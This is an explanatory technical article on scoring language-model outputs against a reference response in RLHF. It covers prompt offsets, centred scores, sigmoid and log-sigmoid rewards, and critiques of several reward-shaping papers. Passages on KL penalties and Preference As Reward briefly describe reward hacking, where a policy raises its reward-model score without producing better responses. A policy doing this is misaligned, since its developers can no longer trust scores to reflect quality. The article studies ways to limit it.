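# Scoring language-model outputs relative to a reference response for the same prompt

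## What does it mean to score a response against a reference?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, that estimates how good the response is. Developers use rewards to train language models and to pick good responses out of a large pool. Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a person or another AI system judges which of two responses to the same prompt is better. These comparisons indicate how far apart the two scores should be but not where zero should be, and the zero point can differ from prompt to prompt.

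Scoring relative to a reference remedies this by subtracting the reward of a second response to the same prompt, the reference response, from the reward of the new one. Many versions then pass the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result can be interpreted as the probability that the new response would win a comparison with the reference.

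### From prompts to rewards

A prompt is the text that a user gives a language model, such as a question, an instruction or a post to summarise. The model writes its response in small pieces of text, called tokens, and usually picks each one partly at random, so one prompt can lead to many different responses. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, a model seen this way is called a policy, written π(y|x), the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y.

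*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) divides the usual training recipe into three phases: supervised fine-tuning, reward learning and reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI carried out these phases for InstructGPT. Labelers wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts, to produce the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. For the reward model, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and every pair within a ranking became one comparison. Reinforcement learning came last and used 31,000 prompts without human labels.

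The reward model usually begins as a copy of the SFT model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and built its reward model by adding one linear layer that outputs a number. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of that work, takes the number at the end-of-response token.

### The Bradley–Terry model

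People often disagree about which of two responses is better. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A reward model therefore needs a rule that turns two scores into a probability, and the common choice is one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

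Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and σ is the sigmoid. The difference between two rewards is the log odds that a labeler prefers the first response to the second. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A difference of 1 gives about 0.73, a difference of 2 about 0.88 and a difference of 4 about 0.98.

Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices. If y_w is the response that the labeler preferred and y_l the one that lost, the loss on that comparison is

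−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser (0.13 for a lead of 2) and large when the order is wrong (2.13 for a deficit of 2). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and treats the Bradley–Terry model as an approximation to a more complicated feedback process. One simplification is that each response has a single score, so the model cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

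### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In the last phase, the policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and generates responses to prompts. The reward model scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. But the reward model is an imperfect proxy for human judgement, so enough training against it can lead to reward hacking, where scores rise but the responses get no better, or get worse.

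The standard precaution is a KL penalty, which takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Stiennon and colleagues wrote the full reward as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ]

The penalty on a response grows as the trained policy raises that response's probability above the SFT model's, and the coefficient β scales the penalty. "Learning to summarize from human feedback" gives two reasons for including it. The penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

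The optimisation needs an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better a response is than expected. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which weights each update by the advantage and clips the update to discourage large policy changes from a single batch of samples. In PPO the expectation comes from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced the critic with a group average. Its method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt (64 in that paper's experiments), subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage then depends entirely on how a response compares with the others sampled for that prompt (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,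 2025).

### The prompt offset

Suppose someone takes a trained reward model and adds an amount c(x) to every score for prompt x. The amount may differ between prompts but not between responses to the same prompt. The loss on each comparison stays exactly as it was:

−log σ( [r(x, y_w) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_l) + c(x)] ) = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The amount c(x) is a prompt offset. Two reward models that differ only in their offsets predict the same preferences, so they fit any set of comparisons equally well. *Direct Preference Optimization* puts them in the same equivalence class, and *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the comparison data cannot identify the reward.

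Any Bradley–Terry model has this freedom to shift scores by a constant. For a single pool of items that all compete with one another, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes the scores with a single constraint, that they sum to zero. In reward-model data, responses are compared only with other responses to the same prompt, so each prompt needs its own zero point. Similarly, if the teams in two sports leagues never play each other, no number of results within the leagues can show whether the champion of one would beat a mid-table team from the other.

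If a reward model gives 3 to an answer about tax law and 1 to a poem, the comparisons it was trained on are no basis for ranking the answer above the poem. The model may still have learned something about prompts, since the same weights score all of them, but the loss does not require it. Experiments are needed to find out whether raw scores carry such information.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that the offset can never change which of several responses to one prompt scores highest. When a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps the top 30%, however, the offset can affect which ones are kept.

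Some training methods restrict the offset in a reward model's scores for a prompt. A model trained by regression on numerical ratings cannot shift its scores freely, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note, because its error grows when the scores for a prompt drift away from the ratings for that prompt. Pairwise training can include a penalty with a similar effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an option in the TRL software library that penalises rewards whose mean is not zero, and Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested a loss that adds the squares of both rewards in a pair. Squaring the rewards fixes the offset, but not in a way that shows how good the responses are. For any given gap between two scores, the penalty is smallest when the scores are equally far from zero on either side, whether both responses are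 excellent or both are poor.

### The centred score and the win probability

The alternative is to leave the reward model alone and subtract. With y_ref as the reference response to prompt x, the centred score is

r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)

Any offset is present in both terms, so it cancels:

[r(x, y) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_ref) + c(x)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)

What remains is the quantity inside the Bradley–Terry formula, with the reference in the place of the second response. Applying the sigmoid therefore gives the model's probability that the new response beats the reference:

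σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) ) = P(y beats y_ref | x)

The win probability is the probability that one response beats the reference for the same prompt, whereas a win rate is the share of comparisons won over many prompts. Fu and colleagues use the win probability directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, under the name Preference As Reward, and Wang and colleagues use its logarithm. A raw score can't be interpreted this way, because its sigmoid would be the probability of beating a response that scores exactly zero on that prompt, and nobody knows how good such a response would be.

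A response can score higher than another but beat its reference by less. For example, a new response might score 5.0 on prompt A, where the reference scores 4.5, and 4.0 on prompt B, where the reference scores 2.0.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score of the new response | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Raw score of the reference response | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Centred score | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Win probability | 0.62 | 0.88 |

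The response on prompt A has a higher raw score than the response on prompt B but a lower centred score. Adding 10 to every score for prompt A would raise its raw scores to 15.0 and 14.5 without changing the last two rows of the table. The higher centred score does not prove that the response on prompt B is better, because its reference may have been weak and the reference on prompt A strong. A centred score has a known zero point instead of an unknown one, but that zero point is only as informative as the reference response that sets it.

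Under the Bradley–Terry model, the sigmoid of the gap between two scores equals the win probability, but that probability is the reward model's own estimate, and how well it matches real choices depends on the reward model. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* plotted accuracy against the score gap for reward models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which picked the preferred summary in 63% to 69% of validation comparisons. Accuracy rose with the gap, as expected, but the models were poorly calibrated: the sigmoid of the gap did not match how often the higher-scoring summary was preferred. A win probability of 0.88 from such a model therefore needs checking against human choices.

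When a prompt has several references, the centred score subtracts their mean reward. The offset still cancels, but the sigmoid of the score no longer exactly equals the response's average chance of beating a reference. If a response scores 3 and its two references score 0 and 4, the centred score is 1, and its sigmoid is 0.73. The response has a 0.95 chance of beating the weaker reference and a 0.27 chance of beating the stronger one, an average of 0.61. Fu and colleagues avoid this discrepancy by applying the sigmoid to each difference and then averaging.

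### Reference policies and answer keys

The term "reference policy" has more than one meaning in this literature. *Direct Preference Optimization* uses it for the fixed model in the KL penalty, which is normally the SFT model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use it for whatever generated the reference responses, including its sampling settings. Their usage suits a discussion of scores better, since "starting model" already describes the model in the KL penalty well enough.

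The same SFT model often writes the reference responses and serves as the model from which the KL penalty measures the policy's distance. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for both, generating the reference responses before reinforcement learning begins. The KL penalty compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the same response. A reference response is a second response whose reward is subtracted, and its probability under any model is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues separated the two uses in their harmlessness experiments, where the references were variations on a canned refusal ("I can't answer that") and the KL penalty still tied the policy to the SFT model.

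A reference response is different from an answer key. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check whether a response is correct. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) describes training that uses such checks, giving a correct response a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. A reward of 1 then means "correct" on every prompt, so the scale has no arbitrary offset. A reference response is just another attempt at the prompt and may be wrong, so a new response can beat it and still be wrong.

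### One constant for all prompts

Early reward-model researchers also shifted scores, but by a single amount for the whole dataset. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) rescaled the reward to mean 0 and variance 1 over all its prompts and the starting model's responses, to keep the scale consistent across training. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the dataset's human-written reference summaries scored 0 on average. The InstructGPT researchers did the same with their labelers' demonstrations, explaining that shifting all rewards equally does not change the loss.

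The original papers describe this practice as using one average over the dataset. *Direct Preference Optimization* later described it as giving the rewards an expected value of zero "for all x", which could suggest a separate correction for every prompt. The 2024 reproduction of the summarization work also uses a single average, storing the mean reward of all the reference summaries as a bias in the reward model's last layer.

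Subtracting a single constant shifts every score by the same amount, so the prompt offsets remain. In the example above, the two references average 3.25. Subtracting that from the scores of both new responses gives 1.75 on prompt A and 0.75 on prompt B, which is the same order as the raw scores. Stiennon and colleagues could have used a per-prompt reference for the reward, since every post in their data came with a human-written summary, but they used only the average score of those summaries to set the reward's zero point. In evaluation, they used the summaries individually, measuring how often people preferred a model's summary to the reference summary of the same post. The rate was 61% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained with human feedback and 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

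Two papers from 2024 use per-prompt references for reward-model scores. For each prompt, Shen and colleagues sampled several responses from the SFT model and subtracted their mean reward from the scores for that prompt. Wang and colleagues argued that a constant reference level has no fixed meaning when each prompt has its own unknown offset, because the same level may be easy to exceed on one prompt and impossible to reach on another. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source implementations of PPO for language models still normalised rewards with a single mean and standard deviation from a calibration dataset.

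## Does subtracting the reference's score change what the model learns?

Subtracting the reference's score, with no sigmoid afterwards, does not change which policy is best. It shifts every score for a prompt by the same amount, so it cannot favour one response over another. It can still affect training by changing how noisy the updates are, how accurate the critic is and the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty.

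### The expected update

Reinforcement learning moves the policy's weights along the gradient of the expected reward. For one prompt x, that gradient is

Σ_y r(x, y) ∇π(y|x) = E[ r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) ]

where ∇ is the rate of change with respect to the weights and E is the average over responses sampled from the policy. Training uses the right-hand side, because a batch of samples can estimate an average. Subtracting b(x), the reward of the reference response, changes the gradient by

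−Σ_y b(x) ∇π(y|x) = −b(x) ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = −b(x) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the model's weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The reference can be a random sample, as long as its sampling does not depend on the new response. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same identity to rewrite the policy gradient in terms of the reward difference between two sampled responses.

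Suppose a policy has two possible responses, A with reward 5 and B with reward 3, and picks A 60% of the time. A single weight θ sets that probability through π(A) = σ(θ). The gradient of the log probability with respect to θ is 0.4 for A and −0.6 for B, and increasing θ makes A more likely.

| Amount subtracted | Update from a sample of A | Update from a sample of B | Average update | Standard deviation |
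|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | −1.8 | 0.48 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 10 | −2.0 | 4.2 | 0.48 | 3.04 |

With nothing subtracted, sampling B makes B more likely even though it is the worse response, and only the average update over many samples favors A. After subtracting 4, sampling either response makes A more likely. Subtracting 10 leaves the average update unchanged but makes single updates noisier than with the raw rewards. Subtracting the reference's reward therefore reduces noise when that reward is close to the policy's own rewards, and can add noise when it is far from them.

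### The best policy under a KL penalty

*Direct Preference Optimization* gives the policy that maximises the average KL-penalised reward on prompt x:

π*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_SFT(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β )

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y) − b(x) multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(−b(x)/β), so the factor cancels. The paper states the general result as a lemma: two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy.

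This formula assumes that the policy can set its probabilities for each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so it may have to do worse on one to do better on another. Subtraction still doesn't change which policy is best, because it lowers every policy's training objective by the same amount, the average of b(x) over the prompts. This no longer holds if a sigmoid follows the subtraction, because the effect of the reference then depends on the response's own reward.

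### Group averages

GRPO scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt, so a reference reward subtracted from all of them cancels exactly in every batch. If three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 7, their mean is 4 and their differences from it are −2, −1 and 3. Subtracting a reference reward of 5 changes the rewards to −3, −2 and 2 and the mean to −1, but the differences stay the same. The standard deviation by which GRPO divides them also stays the same. The cancellation requires subtracting the same amount from every response in the group. Drawing a separate random reference for each response would add noise that the group mean cannot remove.

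According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), GRPO and its variants are now a standard part of language-model training. Simply subtracting the reference's score is redundant in those pipelines.

Neither method removes a bias that varies between responses to the same prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) studied pairs of prompts that differ in a demographic detail. Its reward model gave the same response a higher reward under the white and male versions of a prompt, and the gap was larger for responses sampled under those versions. GRPO cancels the part of the gap that is the same for all responses to a prompt, but the rest can still teach the policy to answer the two prompts differently.

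### The critic, clipping and reward scaling

In PPO, a critic learns to predict the expected reward. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) notes that the critic needs continual training as the policy changes. An accurate critic would predict the prompt offset, so subtracting the reference's score would not change the advantage, but an inaccurate critic leaves part of the offset in the advantage. Wu and colleagues proved that PPO, starting from the same critic, can make different updates for two reward models that differ only in their offsets.

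In the proof, the reward arrives at the last token and PPO passes it back to earlier tokens, multiplying it by λγ at each step. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and λ controls how much PPO relies on observed rewards instead of the critic's predictions. With λγ = 0.95, an offset of 10 that the critic has not learned adds about 6 to the advantage of a token 10 steps before the end, but only about 0.06 to the advantage of a token 100 steps before the end.

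The formula also implies that a positive offset favours short responses and a negative offset favours long ones, because more of the offset reaches the early tokens when the response is short. This effect disappears once the critic has learned the offset if γ is 1, but it persists if γ is below 1, because the discounted reward then depends on length. The two proofs above do not cover the case where γ is below 1, since they treat a whole response as a single choice with no discount.

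Wu and colleagues designed P3O, an algorithm without a critic that updates the policy using the reward difference between two responses to the same prompt, so adding the same offset to both rewards doesn't change the update. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons. P3O also updates on whole responses instead of single tokens, so the gain may not come from removing the offset.

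Subtracting the reference's score can make the critic's task harder as well as easier. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025), which rewards a policy for beating a ground-truth answer, points out that the policy has no access to that answer when it generates its own. Similarly, a critic given only the prompt can't account for whether a sampled reference was unusually good or bad for that prompt, so this variation in the reference's score stays in the advantage as noise.

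Clipping can also make subtracting the reference's score change what the model learns. PPO stops raising a response's probability once it has grown by a set fraction, and stops lowering it once it has shrunk by that fraction. The sign of the advantage determines which limit applies. An offset that the critic has missed can flip that sign and so change which samples still contribute to the gradient. The proof that the extra terms sum to zero assumes all of them are included, so it no longer applies when clipping removes some.

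Finally, some implementations divide every reward by s, a running standard deviation over all prompts. Dividing the reward by s has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by s. Differences between prompt offsets increase s, which weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty, so removing those differences strengthens the reward.

In six reward models measured by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in scores on a set of rated responses, while human ratings of those responses showed almost no such differences. Removing all of that between-prompt variance would multiply s by 0.81 to 0.60 and give the reward 1.2 to 1.7 times as much weight against the KL penalty. But subtracting the score of a single sampled reference also adds that score's own variance. If reference scores vary as much as those of new responses, s would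 rise by about 15% for the model with the 34% share, and the reward would lose weight.

### Shen and colleagues' contrastive rewards

In 2024, Shen and colleagues reported large gains from subtraction, which they called "contrastive rewards". In their main comparison, they used PPO to train the policy on each new response's reward minus the mean reward of five responses from the SFT model to the same prompt. The policy and the reward model both started from Meta's open-weight Llama 7B.

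The experiments used three sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's dialogues (161,000 pairs), OpenAI's Reddit summaries (117,000 pairs for training) and a safety dataset from Peking University (PKU), with 95,000 training pairs left after filtering. To compare the method with ordinary PPO, the researchers had GPT-4 judge each pair of responses in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. Three annotators then voted on the ties, so the paper's "human" results still use GPT-4's verdict wherever it consistently picked a winner. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses against PPO.

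| Dataset | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4, with people voting on its ties |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 21.7 / 67.6 / 10.7 | 32.4 / 52.9 / 14.7 |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 20.6 / 68.6 / 10.8 | 58.0 / 7.0 / 35.0 |
| Reddit summaries | 39.0 / 49.0 / 12.0 | 59.0 / 13.0 / 31.0 |
| PKU safety | 24.7 / 58.3 / 17.6 | 36.7 / 32.7 / 30.6 |

Wins outnumber losses in every row, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The Anthropic and Reddit rows use only about 100 prompts each. The second set of figures for Reddit summaries adds up to 103%. The second set for helpfulness, 58.0 / 7.0 / 35.0, is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the paper's figures for Reddit summaries against a model trained without a reward model, and another table in the paper gives 48.0 / 22.5 / 29.5 for helpfulness. On summaries and PKU safety, the annotators' votes added about as many losses as wins, so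 the lead there comes almost entirely from GPT-4.

Shen and colleagues also used two other models as judges, and the size of the gain differed between them. UltraRM, a reward model, rated the new method above PPO in 54.4% of comparisons on Anthropic's prompts, while PairRM, which compares two responses directly, did so in 77.2%. According to PairRM, the new method beat PPO more often than it beat the SFT model on all three datasets. This suggests that, by PairRM's standard, the PPO baseline had become worse than the model it started from.

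With a different starting model, Mistral 7B, the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, hardly changed (6.90 against 6.88 for PPO). The average success rate of attacks meant to elicit harmful answers fell from 11.6% to 4.3%.

The paper also reports that contrastive rewards helped most on difficult prompts, meaning those where the SFT model's responses had low rewards. This compares raw rewards across prompts, so a low reward may reflect a prompt's low offset rather than its difficulty.

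### An experiment with centring alone

Wang and colleagues tested subtraction without the sigmoid and found that it did not change performance relative to raw rewards. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO on helpfulness prompts from Anthropic's dataset, using several strengths of the KL penalty. The reference level they subtracted was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the SFT model's rewards on each prompt. They ran PPO for 20,000 steps, which they found was enough for convergence. They attribute the result to the reference cancelling in the formula for the best policy.

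The experiment covers one task and one policy model, but its result matches the theory's prediction. It also compares policies over a range of distances from the SFT model. Shen and colleagues used a single KL coefficient, 0.05, and did not compare policies at equal distances. Their gains could therefore come from a difference in how far their policy and the PPO baseline moved from the SFT model.

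A difference in reward scaling makes this more plausible. Shen and colleagues found that dividing by the running standard deviation slowed learning, because the deviation kept growing and the rewards kept shrinking. They dropped the division and multiplied the centred reward by a ratio instead:

(running mean of the raw reward) / (running mean of the centred reward)

If the raw rewards average 4 and the centred rewards 0.5, the ratio is 8, and gaps between responses to the same prompt count eight times as much relative to the KL penalty. The ratio is also unstable, because the centred rewards should average about zero at the start of training, when the policy is still the SFT model that generated the references. Dividing by a number near zero can make the ratio very large, and a negative centred average with a positive raw average would reverse the sign of every reward. The paper does not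 mention a safeguard, or say whether the PPO baseline kept the old division.

This suggests that the scaling, not the subtraction, produced much of the gain, but neither paper tests that inference. The critic could also have contributed. Shen and colleagues list the discount factor γ as 0.95. At that value, an offset affects which response lengths training favours, so removing the offset would change the result. Training with and without subtraction could settle the question if the scaling were kept fixed, γ were set to 1 and the policies were compared at the same distance from the SFT model.

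### Does subtraction penalise an uncertain reward model?

Shen and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason for the gains. Their Theorem 3.1 considers rewards that are either 0 or 1 and a reward model that makes mistakes. Let c₀ be the probability that it gives 1 to a bad response, c₁ the probability that it gives 0 to a good one, and p the probability that the policy's response is good. The theorem says that the expected centred reward is

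(1 − c₀ − c₁) × P(the two rewards differ) × (2p − 1)

The factor 1 − c₀ − c₁ shrinks as the reward model becomes less reliable. The paper concludes that subtraction reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is uncertain. But the expected raw reward already contains the same factor:

p(1 − c₁) + (1 − p)c₀ = c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁)p

If the reference is good with probability q and the error rates are the same for both responses, the expected reward after subtraction is (1 − c₀ − c₁)(p − q). Subtraction removes the term c₀, which had no effect on training because it was the same for every policy. With c₀ = 0.1 and c₁ = 0.2, raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the expected reward by 0.07 with or without subtraction. Errors weaken the training signal, but subtraction doesn't weaken it further.

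The theorem's formula is also wrong. Suppose the reward model makes no mistakes and the policy is still identical to the SFT model, with a 0.9 chance of a good response. The expected difference between two independent samples must then be zero, but the formula gives 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.144.

The proof fails because it assumes that the two rewards are equally likely to agree whether the new response is good or bad. In this example they agree with probability 0.9 when it is good and 0.1 when it is bad. The proof also uses c₀ in one place where its definitions require c₁, but correcting that would not remove the 0.144. The paper describes the factor 2p − 1 as usefully reducing the weight of difficult prompts, but the correct expression has no such factor.

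### Learning the offset instead of sampling it

An offset can also come from a trained predictor, without any reference responses. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) added a second output to the reward model that predicts a number C from the prompt alone. A new term in the loss penalises the squared distance between C and the rewards of both responses in each pair, with a weight of 0.05 in the main experiments. This pushes C towards the average reward for the prompt, and PPO trains on the reward minus C. The paper justifies the subtraction by citing the benefits that Shen and colleagues claimed, including the penalty on uncertainty.

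A bias towards certain formats motivated the method. For a prompt requesting an advertisement about healthy eating, an ordinary reward model gave −3.01 to a technical article on the topic and −3.15 to an advertisement. The new reward model ranked the advertisement first, giving it −4.19 and the article −5.76. Subtraction cannot have caused this change, because C depends only on the prompt and is the same for both responses. The added loss term must have changed the reward model itself. Subtracting a reference's reward would not remove the bias either, because it lowers or raises both scores equally, while the bias favours one response over the other.

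Wang, Shi and colleagues used Llama 2 7B for both the reward model and the policy. On its own, their method had mixed results compared with ordinary PPO training:

| Test of the trained policy | Ordinary reward model | With the learned offset |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 43.82 | 43.84 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 29.53 | 31.61 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 31.65 | 30.99 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 36.57 | 38.50 |
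| MT-Bench (conversation) | 3.09 | 2.98 |

The reward model became less accurate at judging chat responses, where its benchmark score fell from 89.66 to 73.97, but it improved on safety and reasoning. Wang, Shi and colleagues raised the MT-Bench score to 3.67 by combining the learned offset with a correction for response length. These comparisons change the reward model's loss and subtract C at the same time. Since subtracting C leaves the best policy unchanged, the altered reward model is the likelier cause of both the gains and the declines.

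## What do the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid add?

Subtracting the reference's reward doesn't change the gap between two responses to the same prompt. Applying a sigmoid or a log-sigmoid (the natural logarithm of the sigmoid) after the subtraction does change it, by an amount that depends on the reference. Both functions flatten above the reference, so further improvement adds less to the score of a response that is already well above it.

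For example, suppose two responses have raw rewards of 3 and 5:

| Reward of the reference | Gap after subtraction | Gap after the sigmoid | Gap after the log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.04 | 1.96 |

When the reference scores 0, both responses are so much better than it that either function gives them almost the same value, near its maximum. When the reference scores 8, the sigmoid gives them almost the same value, near its minimum, while the log-sigmoid preserves nearly the whole gap between them. The reference's reward now determines where the curve bends, so it is part of the training objective.

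Without a reference, the prompt offset would largely determine where a response falls on the sigmoid. An offset of +5 would move ordinary responses onto the flat upper part, and an offset of −5 would move them onto the flat lower part. The policy would learn little from either prompt, for reasons unrelated to the quality of its responses. Wang and colleagues therefore consider it a mistake to apply the log-sigmoid directly to Bradley–Terry rewards.

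### Deriving the log-sigmoid

Wang and colleagues start from a goal for the trained policy and work out which reward leads to it. Suppose that each response is either good or not, and that p(good | x, y) is the probability that a person would call response y good. The goal is a policy that writes what the SFT model would write, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, that policy is

π(y | x, good) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) p(good | x, y)

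where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that makes the probabilities sum to 1". Nobody would need reinforcement learning to sample from this policy. It would be enough to draw responses from the SFT model, ask a person about each one and discard those that the person did not call good.

An exponent controls how strongly the policy favours good responses:

π_target(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) p(good | x, y)^(1/β)

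Wang and colleagues write γ for this β. With β = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule again. With β = 0.1 it uses the tenth power of p, which is the probability that ten independent judges would all call the response good.

The next step is to find a reward u(x, y) that makes this target the best policy. With u in place of r, the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) exp( u(x, y)/β )

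The two formulas agree if exp(u/β) = p^(1/β), and taking logarithms gives u = log p(good | x, y).

It remains to say what "good" means. Wang and colleagues call a response good if a person would prefer it to the reference response. The Bradley–Terry model then supplies the probability, σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) ), and the reward becomes

u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) )

We need a reference response only because the reward model was trained on comparisons. If it had instead been trained on responses individually labeled "good" or "not good", its output r would be the log odds that a response is good, and we could use log σ(r) without a reference.

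The derivation assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and also depends on the goal. The logarithm appears because the target multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by a power of p. A different goal would lead to a different function, so the derivation does not show that the log-sigmoid is the best choice in general.

### Moving from 0.99 to 0.999

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses that beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. The responses' centred scores are their log odds, 4.60 and 6.91, which differ by 2.31. If training uses the raw reward with β = 1, the ratio of the better response's probability to the other's is exp(2.31), or about 10, times as large under the best policy as under the SFT model. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

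A weaker KL penalty widens the gap between the two factors. Lowering β to 0.1 raises each to the tenth power, which gives about 11 billion for the raw reward and 1.09 for the log-sigmoid.

For poor responses, the two rewards have nearly the same effect. At β = 1, raising the win probability from 0.01 to 0.10 multiplies the relative odds by 11 under the raw reward and by 10 under the log-sigmoid. The log-sigmoid therefore keeps most of the incentive to improve responses that lose, while removing most of it for responses that already win easily.

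Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably distinguish a response with a 0.99 probability of beating the reference from one with a 0.999 probability, so rewarding the tenfold difference in odds would mostly amplify noise. They add that a person would see little difference between the two responses if the reference is good. If the reference is poor, however, a mediocre answer may have a win probability of 0.99 and an excellent one 0.999, and the log-sigmoid would discard a difference worth learning.

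### Combining several reward models

The logarithm is also useful when developers want a response to be good in several ways at once, such as helpful and harmless. Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgements of the two qualities are independent. The probability that the response is good in both ways is then the product of two win probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of two log-sigmoids. Adding the transformed rewards therefore trains the policy to satisfy both criteria.

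Adding raw rewards lets a strength in one quality make up for a weakness in another. In the paper's example, one response beats its references with probability 0.9 on both qualities, and another does so with probability 0.45 on one quality and 0.99 on the other.

| | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.45 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of centred scores | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Sum of win probabilities | 1.80 | 1.44 |
| Probability of winning on both | 0.81 | 0.45 |

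The two responses' centred scores have the same total, so training on that sum would not favour either response. With the log-sigmoids and β = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the balanced response by 1.8. Adding plain win probabilities also favours the balanced response in this case. But that sum is the expected number of qualities on which a response wins, and it still allows one quality to compensate for another.

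Wang and colleagues adjust the emphasis between the two terms through the references rather than through weights. A lower reference for one quality makes its term flatten sooner, which leaves more incentive to improve the other quality.

### Using the win probability itself

Fu and colleagues first posted Preference As Reward (PAR) in 2025 and revised it in January 2026. It omits the logarithm:

u(x, y) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) )

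The average of this reward over prompts and sampled responses is the reward model's estimate of the policy's win rate against the references. PAR therefore trains the policy on an estimate of a metric that researchers often use to evaluate it.

The log-sigmoid can rank policies differently from the sigmoid. Suppose policy A has a win probability of 0.5 on each of two prompts, while policy B has 0.99 on one and 0.10 on the other. B has the higher average win probability (0.545 against 0.5), so PAR ranks B higher. The average log-sigmoid is −0.69 for A and −1.16 for B, so Wang and colleagues' reward gives A the higher score.

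Both rewards belong to a family that Azar and colleagues defined. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the policy maximises the average of Ψ(p) minus a KL penalty, where p is the win probability and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) gives the centred score, and therefore ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ψ(p) = p gives PAR, and Ψ(p) = log p gives the log-sigmoid.

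*Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves that, under the Bradley–Terry model and without a KL penalty, a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response maximises every objective of this kind against every reference. The curves lead to different results only when something keeps the model from reaching that policy, such as a KL penalty, weights shared between prompts or stopping training early.

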